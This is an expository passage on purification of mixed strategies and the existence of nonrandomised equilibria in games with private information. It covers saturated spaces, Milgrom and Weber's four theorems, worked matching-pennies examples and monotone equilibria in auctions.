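A standard example of a saturated space is an uncountable family of independent fair coin tosses. Any measurable real-valued function of the signal depends on only countably many of the tosses, so some are always left unused. In general, a probability space is saturated exactly when, within every event of positive probability, no countable family of events generates all the others up to sets of probability zero.

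Greinecker and Podczeck (2013), in *Purification and Independence*, use the spare randomness to give a short proof that a purification exists for any countable list of payoffs with integrable bounds. Together, the payoffs and the strategy δ use only the information in some countable family of events. Saturation provides a random number w(t), uniform on [0,1], that is a function of the signal but independent of this information. We can use w(t) in place of the random number r in the earlier lottery over rules g(t, r) and set

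f(t) = g(t, w(t)).

This rule is nonrandomised and matches δ on every payoff in the list. For example, if Eisele's signal comes with a spare coin toss, the decision-maker can choose b/2 after heads and (b + 1)/2 after tails.

Wang and Zhang (2010), in *Purification, Saturation and the Exact Law of Large Numbers*, instead draw an action separately at each signal, with the draws at almost all pairs of signals independent. We saw that a measurable lottery over rules on [0,1] cannot produce such draws. On a saturated space, a larger collection of measurable events makes them possible, and the law of large numbers then holds exactly. With probability one, the draws produce a nonrandomised rule that matches δ on all of the countably many payoffs.

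The first results of this kind used Loeb spaces, a class of probability spaces from nonstandard analysis. Loeb and Sun (2006), in *Purification of measure-valued maps*, proved that purifications exist on these spaces when the actions form a complete separable metric space, and gave a counterexample showing that the result can fail on other spaces. Konrad Podczeck extended the result to all saturated spaces. Loeb and Sun (2009), in *Purification and saturation*, then showed how to obtain this extension from a general technique that Hoover and Keisler introduced in 1984.

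Keisler and Sun prove that an atomless space is saturated if it satisfies the defining condition for even one distribution τ for which the unit interval [0,1] fails it. Saturation is a strong assumption. Hosoya and Yu (2021) point out in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets* that no complete separable metric space with a probability on its Borel sets is saturated. This rules out signals that consist of a real number or a sequence of real numbers, the usual choice in applications. Hosoya and Yu also think it unlikely that players in real situations receive signals as varied as saturation requires.

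A particular problem may need much less than saturation. Suppose the signal is uniform on [0,1], but the payoffs and the strategy δ depend only on its odd-numbered binary digits. The even-numbered digits then form an independent uniform random number, so Greinecker and Podczeck's construction still works. A decision-maker might similarly use the last digits of a precise measurement if they have no bearing on the payoffs.

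### Approximate purification

Even if the signal has no spare randomness, a nonrandomised rule may closely approximate a randomised one. In Eisele's example, if we divide the signals into 1,000 equal intervals and choose b/2 and (b + 1)/2 on alternate intervals, the probability that the action is at most x differs from x by no more than 0.0005 for every x between 0 and 1. We can make this difference as small as we like by using more intervals.

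Hosoya and Yu prove a general result for games with compact metric action sets and payoffs that are continuous in the actions and have an integrable bound. They assume that a player's signal remains atomless even when the other players' signals are known. Then, for every ε > 0, each of that player's behavioural strategies has a nonrandomised replacement that changes expected payoffs by less than ε, whatever strategies the other players use. Each combination of the others' strategies defines a different payoff, so the same replacement works for infinitely many payoffs at once.

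The replacement also uses only finitely many actions, which suits people who cannot finely adjust their behaviour. The proof approximates the original strategy by strategies that use finitely many distributions, each on finitely many actions. Robert Aumann and colleagues had proved the result for finite action sets in 1983.

How close an approximation is depends on the payoffs used to test it. In Eisele's example, let S be the set of signals at which a nonrandomised rule chooses b/2. Its actions below ½ form a set half as long as S, and its actions above ½ form a set half as long as the complement of S, so together they have length ½, however finely the rule alternates. A payoff of 1 on these actions and 0 on all others gives the rule an expected payoff of 1 and the fair coin ½.

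## Do games with private information have equilibria without randomisation?

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser would have won by choosing differently, so the game has no equilibrium without randomisation.

Let x be player 1's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, and let y be the same difference for player 2. The expected payoffs are xy for player 1 and −xy for player 2, so the best replies are:

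| Opponent's strategy | Player 1's best replies | Player 2's best replies |
|---|---|---|
| Heads more likely than tails | Heads | Tails |
| Fair coin | Every strategy | Every strategy |
| Tails more likely than heads | Tails | Heads |

In this game, every set of best replies contains a nonrandomised strategy, as the extreme-point argument implies. But that argument holds the opponent's strategy fixed, and two strategies are best replies to each other only if both players toss fair coins. If player 1 always chooses heads instead, player 1's payoff stays the same as long as player 2 keeps tossing, but player 2 now does better by always choosing tails.

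Existence proofs show that there is a fixed point, meaning a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The usual fixed-point theorems need the sets of best replies to be convex. In matching pennies, the best replies to an opponent who tosses a fair coin are all the values from −1 to 1, which form a convex set. The nonrandomised best replies are only the two ends of this interval, which do not form a convex set.

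### Milgrom and Weber's four theorems

In a game with private information, each player i observes a signal tᵢ and then chooses an action aᵢ. The payoff uᵢ can depend on everybody's actions and signals, and on a state t₀ that nobody observes. A common prior gives the joint distribution of the state and the signals. John Harsanyi introduced these games and, according to *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024), proved that an equilibrium exists if all the sets in the game are finite.

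*Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* contains four main theorems for more general games:

1. If payoffs are equicontinuous and information is absolutely continuous (two conditions explained below), the game has an equilibrium in distributional strategies.
2. The game has a nonrandomised equilibrium if each player has finitely many actions, the common state has finitely many values, the signals are independent given the state, each signal has an atomless distribution in every state, and no player's payoff depends on the other players' signals.
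3. Under weaker conditions, there is a nonrandomised ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. This is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.
4. If a sequence of games converges in a suitable sense, any limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game.

Payoffs are equicontinuous if, for every ε > 0, there is an event of probability at least 1 − ε on which small changes in the actions have small effects on the payoffs, with the same bound for all signals in the event. This always holds when there are finitely many actions. It also holds when the action sets are compact metric spaces and the payoffs are continuous in the actions. To see this, let mₖ(t) be the largest change in payoff at signals t when the actions move by at most 1/k. For each t, mₖ(t) tends to 0 as k grows. By Egorov's theorem, this convergence is uniform outside an event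 of arbitrarily small probability.

Information is absolutely continuous if the prior gives probability zero to every event that would have probability zero if signals were independent with the same marginals. The prior then has a density q(t) relative to that independent distribution. *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* uses the first theorem for students whose types are drawn without replacement from a common pool. With two students and ten equally likely types, q is 10/9 if their types differ and 0 if they are the same.

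### Why an equilibrium exists

We can leave out the common state by averaging the payoffs over it. Let μᵢ be the distribution of player i's signal. The expected payoff is then

Uᵢ(δ) = ∫ ∫ uᵢ(a, t) q(t) δ₁(da₁ | t₁) … δₙ(daₙ | tₙ) μ₁(dt₁) … μₙ(dtₙ).

This is the expected payoff in another game, with independent signals and payoffs uᵢq. Each player's set of strategies is convex and compact in the narrow topology, and Uᵢ is affine in player i's own strategy. If Uᵢ is also jointly continuous in all the strategies, the sets of best replies are nonempty, closed and convex, and vary upper hemicontinuously with the opponents' strategies. Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium.

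Joint continuity is not automatic, because the payoff contains products of strategies. As we saw, it fails for two team members who observe the same signal and both follow the alternating rule rₙ. Their actions agree for every n, but each strategy converges narrowly to a fair coin toss, and two independent tosses agree only half the time.

With independent signals, this cannot happen. If a test function is a product of one factor for each player, each depending only on that player's signal and action, its expected value is the product of the players' separate expected values, and each of these converges. Under absolutely continuous information, the density q contains all the correlation between the signals and does not change with the strategies. Finite sums of these product functions approximate uᵢq as closely as we like, so the expected payoffs converge too.

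*Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* includes a new result on the convergence of such products and uses it to prove directly that equilibria exist in behavioural strategies. Balder's theorem removes the need for a metric on the signals and replaces Milgrom and Weber's assumption of bounded payoffs with an integrable bound.

In his lectures on Young measures, Balder studies equilibria by means of variational inequalities. For the games considered here, we can use an inequality of Ky Fan's. For two combinations of strategies δ and δ′, let

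Φ(δ, δ′) = Σᵢ [Uᵢ(δ′ᵢ, δ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(δ)],

where δ₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone except player i. This adds up what each player would gain by switching alone from δᵢ to δ′ᵢ. It is continuous in δ, affine in δ′ and zero if δ′ = δ. By Ky Fan's inequality, some δ\* satisfies Φ(δ\*, δ′) ≤ 0 for every δ′. If δ′ differs from δ\* only in player i's strategy, the sum has a single term, and so player i can't gain by deviating. Hence δ\* is an equilibrium.

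In matching pennies, Φ equals x′y − xy′, and its maximum for given x and y is |x| + |y|. This maximum is 2 for any nonrandomised combination, because the loser can turn a loss of 1 into a win of 1. The maximum is zero only if both players toss fair coins.

The fourth theorem also follows from continuity. Suppose the prior is fixed and the payoff functions converge uniformly. In each game, each player's equilibrium strategy gives at least as high a payoff as any given alternative. This inequality carries over to the limit, so the limiting strategies form an equilibrium. However, the limiting game may have further equilibria. For example, if a single player chooses a to be 0 or 1 and has payoff a/n in the nth game, then a = 1 is the only optimal choice for every n, but the limiting payoff is always zero, so every strategy is optimal in the limit.

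### Without absolute continuity or a common prior

Information is not absolutely continuous if two players observe the same continuously distributed signal. An equilibrium may still exist. For instance, if all players see only the same signal, they can play an equilibrium of the ordinary game that each value of the signal defines. But with more complicated information there may be no equilibrium, even if the action sets are finite. *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lists three examples. Simon constructed a game without an equilibrium in 2003, Hellman found a simpler one in 2014 that does not even have approximate equilibria, and Friedenberg and Meier gave another in 2017.

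Kojevnikov and Song extend the condition to players without a common prior. They require a single distribution ν with independent components such that every player, whatever their type, gives probability zero to any event about the state and the others' types that has probability zero under ν. For example, suppose player i, whose type is tᵢ, believes the other player's type is normally distributed with mean r·tᵢ and variance σᵢ², where r is between 0 and 1. These beliefs come from a common prior only if σ₁² = σ₂², but they always satisfy the new condition.

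In their proof, they use ν as an artificial common prior and put the densities of the beliefs into the payoffs. They show that the original game has an equilibrium exactly when this artificial game has one for some suitable ν. Since these equilibria must be optimal at every type, they also have to choose best replies for the types with probability zero. The result covers some payoffs that are discontinuous in the actions, such as those in their example of competing firms.

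### Replacing the coins in an equilibrium

If the players in matching pennies each observe their own independent signal, uniform on [0,1], before they choose, the game has an equilibrium without randomisation. Each player chooses heads when their signal is above ½ and tails otherwise, so each faces an opponent who chooses heads half the time.

To purify an equilibrium, we must replace each player's strategy with a nonrandomised one without changing the other players' incentives. Under the hypotheses of Milgrom and Weber's second theorem, this requires only finitely many equations to hold. Given the common state, the other players' signals contain no further information about player i's signal and do not affect player i's payoff, so opponents matter to player i only through the distribution of their actions in each state. If there are finitely many actions and states, the Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz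 theorem gives each player a nonrandomised rule that preserves these distributions and the player's own expected payoff.

A nonrandomised strategy that replaces a randomised one must produce the same distribution of actions in every state. In the earlier example, where the signal t is uniform in one state and has density 2t in another, the rule "heads when t > ½" gives heads with probability ½ in the first state but ¾ in the second. An opponent with a high signal of the same kind thinks the second state likely and can exploit this.

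Khan and colleagues distinguish three properties that the new strategies may have:

1. They give each player the same expected payoff.
2. They give the same distribution of actions in each state.
3. At almost every signal, they use only actions that had positive probability before.

The second and third properties do not imply the first. Suppose that a decision-maker with a uniform signal t tosses a fair coin to choose between actions 0 and 1. Action 1 always pays 0, while action 0 pays 1 if t < ½ and 0 otherwise. Tossing the coin gives an expected payoff of ¼. The rule "play 1 if t < ½, and 0 otherwise" has the second and third properties, but its payoff is 0. This problem does not arise in an equilibrium, because all the actions a player uses at a given signal are equally good.

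For the second and third properties, Milgrom and Weber cited a companion paper by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz on statistical decisions. Khan and colleagues point out that this paper proves only the first two properties, so Milgrom and Weber's purification result does not follow from it directly. They fill the gap by adding one payoff to the list that the new rule must match. This payoff is 1 if the action has probability zero under the original strategy at that signal, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0 under the original strategy and so must be 0 under the new rule, which means the new rule can take such actions only at signals with total probability zero. They then prove that every combination of strategies, whether or not it is an equilibrium, has a purification with all three properties. The first two properties are enough to show that some equilibrium is nonrandomised.

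Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal had proved a related theorem in 1982, that every equilibrium in their model has a nonrandomised counterpart with the same payoffs. In this model, player i's payoff depends on a variable sᵢ that the player may not observe directly. For example, tᵢ could be an investor's forecast and sᵢ the actual return. The two can be correlated, but both are independent of the other players' signals. Khan and colleagues reduce this to Milgrom and Weber's model by replacing the payoff with its expected value given tᵢ, so the common state has only one value. Milgrom and Weber's model is more general because the signals can be correlated through the common state.

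Khan and colleagues also apply the method to games with a continuum of players, where the players take the place of the signals. For instance, if every driver tosses a coin to choose between two equally fast roads, there is an equivalent equilibrium in which half the drivers always take one road and half always take the other.

### Small private differences in payoffs

In matching pennies with independent signals that do not affect payoffs, both choices are equally good at every signal, so the players have no positive reason to follow their rules. Greinecker and Podczeck distinguish this kind of purification from Harsanyi's 1973 approach, which slightly changes the payoffs.

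Suppose that player i receives a bonus of 0.1·tᵢ for choosing heads, where t₁ and t₂ are independent and uniform on [0,1], and only player i knows tᵢ. Heads is better than tails by 2y + 0.1t₁ for player 1 and by −2x + 0.1t₂ for player 2. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads if t₁ is above 0.487, and player 2 does so if t₂ is above 0.512. Their probabilities of heads are therefore about 0.513 and 0.488. Each player now strictly prefers the side they choose, unless tᵢ is exactly at the cutoff. As the bonus shrinks to zero, both probabilities approach ½, so players who each have a small private reason to prefer one side behave approximately as if they were tossing fair coins.

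### A game with correlated signals

Now suppose the signals (t₁, t₂) in matching pennies are uniformly distributed on the triangle 0 ≤ t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ 1 and do not affect the payoffs. The game has no equilibrium without randomisation, even though both signals have atomless distributions and information is absolutely continuous because the prior has a density.

Let f(s) be player 1's probability of heads minus their probability of tails when t₁ = s, and define g(t) in the same way for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is

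U₁ = 2 ∫₀¹ f(s) [∫ₛ¹ g(t) dt] ds.

Either player can secure an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a fair coin. Since the payoffs add up to 0, both must equal 0 in any equilibrium. But player 1 can choose the sign of f(s) to match the sign of the inner integral, which gives

2 ∫₀¹ |∫ₛ¹ g(t) dt| ds.

This must also be 0, so the integral of g from s to 1 is 0 for every s. Therefore g(t) = 0 for almost every t, which means that player 2 tosses a fair coin. By the same argument, player 1 does too.

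Given t₂ = θ, player 1's signal is uniform on [0, θ]. A nonrandomised rule would look like a fair coin to every type of player 2 only if it chose heads on half of [0, θ] for every θ. As we have seen, no rule can do this. Player 2's signal here acts like a common state with infinitely many values.

The players can still come close to an equilibrium without randomising. If both follow the alternating rule rₙ, each has an expected payoff of 0, and the best deviation earns 1/2ⁿ. With n = 10, neither player can gain more than 0.001 by deviating.

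The same calculation works for a game with independent signals. Let t₁ and t₂ be independent and uniform on [0,1], and let the stake be 2 if t₁ ≤ t₂ and 0 otherwise. The expected payoffs are the same functions of f and g as before, so in equilibrium both players must again toss fair coins. Independent signals therefore don't guarantee an equilibrium without randomisation if payoffs depend on the other player's signal.

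### A continuum of actions

Even when signals are independent and each player's payoff depends only on the actions and that player's own signal, a nonrandomised equilibrium can fail to exist if there are infinitely many actions. Khan, Rath and Sun showed this in 1999 with a two-player game. As He and colleagues describe it, both players choose actions from [−1,1], each player's signal is uniform on [0,1], and the payoffs are continuous.

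The following game has the same features. Let

K(a, b) = sign(ab) · min(|a|, |b|),

which is continuous and changes sign when either action does. The payoffs are

u₁ = −2·| |a| − t₁ | + K(a, b) and u₂ = −2·| |b| − t₂ | − K(a, b).

*Each player chooses between two actions.* If player 1 chooses an action whose size |a| differs from t₁ by d, moving to the action of size t₁ with the same sign improves the first term by 2d and changes the second by at most d. So player 1 always chooses t₁ or −t₁, and player 2 similarly chooses t₂ or −t₂.

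*They must choose by fair coin.* Let g(t) be the probability that player 2 chooses t minus the probability of −t. When t₁ = s, player 1 can earn |G(s)| by choosing the better sign, where

G(s) = ∫₀¹ min(s, t) g(t) dt.

As in the triangle game, each player can secure a payoff of 0 by tossing a fair coin, and the payoffs add up to 0 once each player chooses an action of the right size. So G must be 0 everywhere. Its slope at s is the integral of g from s to 1. This integral must therefore be 0 for every s, so again g(t) = 0 at almost every t.

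In the only equilibrium, the actions are uniformly distributed on [−1,1]. As in Eisele's example, a rule that picks t or −t at each signal without randomising cannot produce this distribution.

If we allow only multiples of 1/n as actions, Milgrom and Weber's second theorem applies and gives a nonrandomised equilibrium. Every action in [−1,1] is within 1/(2n) of a multiple of 1/n, and a player's payoff changes by at most three times the change in their own action. So no player could gain more than 3/(2n) if all actions became available. As n grows, these equilibria converge narrowly to the fair coins, because the limit must be an equilibrium and the fair coins are the only one.

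Hosoya and Yu prove a general result of this kind for compact metric action sets, extending a corollary of Milgrom and Weber's. They assume that information is absolutely continuous and that each player's signal remains atomless after we learn any one other player's signal. For every ε > 0, the game then has a nonrandomised ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only finitely many actions. The proof starts with an equilibrium from Balder's theorem and replaces each player's strategy with a nonrandomised one. Even if only some players switch to their new strategies, the result is an ε-equilibrium and everyone's payoff changes by less than ε.

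### When are exact nonrandomised equilibria certain to exist?

Hosoya and Yu report a 2014 result of Khan and Zhang that, in games with a continuum of actions, the signal spaces must be saturated for every equilibrium to have an exactly equivalent nonrandomised one, whatever the payoffs. Saturation is also sufficient. Wang and Zhang prove that if the signal spaces are saturated and signals are conditionally independent, every combination of strategies has many purifications, even when payoffs are discontinuous.

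A weaker condition is enough for some games. The game with actions from −1 to 1, as in Eisele's example, has an equilibrium without randomisation if each player's signal comes with a coin toss that is independent of everything else and does not affect the payoffs.

He and Sun (2013) generalise this idea in *On the diffuseness of incomplete information game* by separating the information that affects a player's payoff from all the information on which the player can act. Their condition is that every event of positive probability contains a smaller event that the full information distinguishes and the payoff-relevant information does not, even if we ignore events of probability zero. Under this condition, a nonrandomised equilibrium exists if signals are independent, each player's payoff depends only on the player's own signal and the actions, action sets are compact metric spaces, and payoffs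 are continuous with an integrable bound. Saturation ensures this for all payoff functions, while He and Sun's condition needs to hold only for the payoffs in the given game.

Greinecker and Podczeck allow payoffs to depend in any way on the other players' information. They divide each player's information into a part that others may know about and a secret part, which must be independent of all the other players' secret parts taken together. The secret part must also be saturated, and countably many events must generate the other part. Players can then use the secret part in place of a random device, which Aumann called a "secret roulette wheel". In the triangle game, for instance, each player could replace the coin with it without revealing anything through the correlated signals.

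A condition from He and colleagues is both necessary and sufficient, and it allows correlated signals and payoffs that depend on other players' signals. It requires the product uᵢ(a, t)q(t) of payoff and density to be a sum of finitely many terms. Each term has one factor that depends only on the actions and on coarser information about the signals. Its other factors are weights that each depend only on one player's signal. "Coarser" means the same as in He and Sun's condition.

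Milgrom and Weber's second theorem fits this pattern, with one term for each state and each combination of actions. The triangle game does not, because a function that equals 1 when s ≤ t and 0 otherwise cannot be written as a finite sum of products of a function of s and a function of t.

Under this condition, every behavioural equilibrium has a nonrandomised counterpart with the same expected payoffs and distributions of actions, even conditional on events in the players' information. The condition must hold if every game in a general class is to have a nonrandomised equilibrium. But a single game can violate it and still have such an equilibrium, for example if each player has an action that is best whatever the others do. He and colleagues also extend their existence result to some games with discontinuous payoffs, such as all-pay auctions, where a small change in a bid can break a tie.

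### Rules that rise with the signal

Many economic models have nonrandomised equilibria for a different reason. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform on [0,1], and one of them always bids half their value. If the other has value v and bids b, with b at most ½, they win with probability 2b and their expected payoff is 2b(v − b). This is largest at b = v/2, so both bidding half their value is an equilibrium.

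Athey (2001) proves that equilibria without randomisation exist in games that satisfy a single-crossing condition. The condition requires that, whenever the opponents' actions never decrease with their signals, a player's incentive to choose a higher action persists as their own signal rises. The player then has a best reply that never decreases with their signal. Signals and values may be correlated across players.

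With finitely many actions and a one-dimensional signal, such a rule is a list of cutoffs at which the player moves to a higher action. These lists form a compact convex set, so averaging two of them gives another nonrandomised rule. Fixed-point theorems can therefore use convexity in the cutoffs instead of convexity from randomisation. In matching pennies on the triangle, the condition fails for player 2, who wants to choose differently from player 1. If player 1 chooses heads only above some cutoff below ½, player 2 does best by choosing heads at low signals and tails at high ones.
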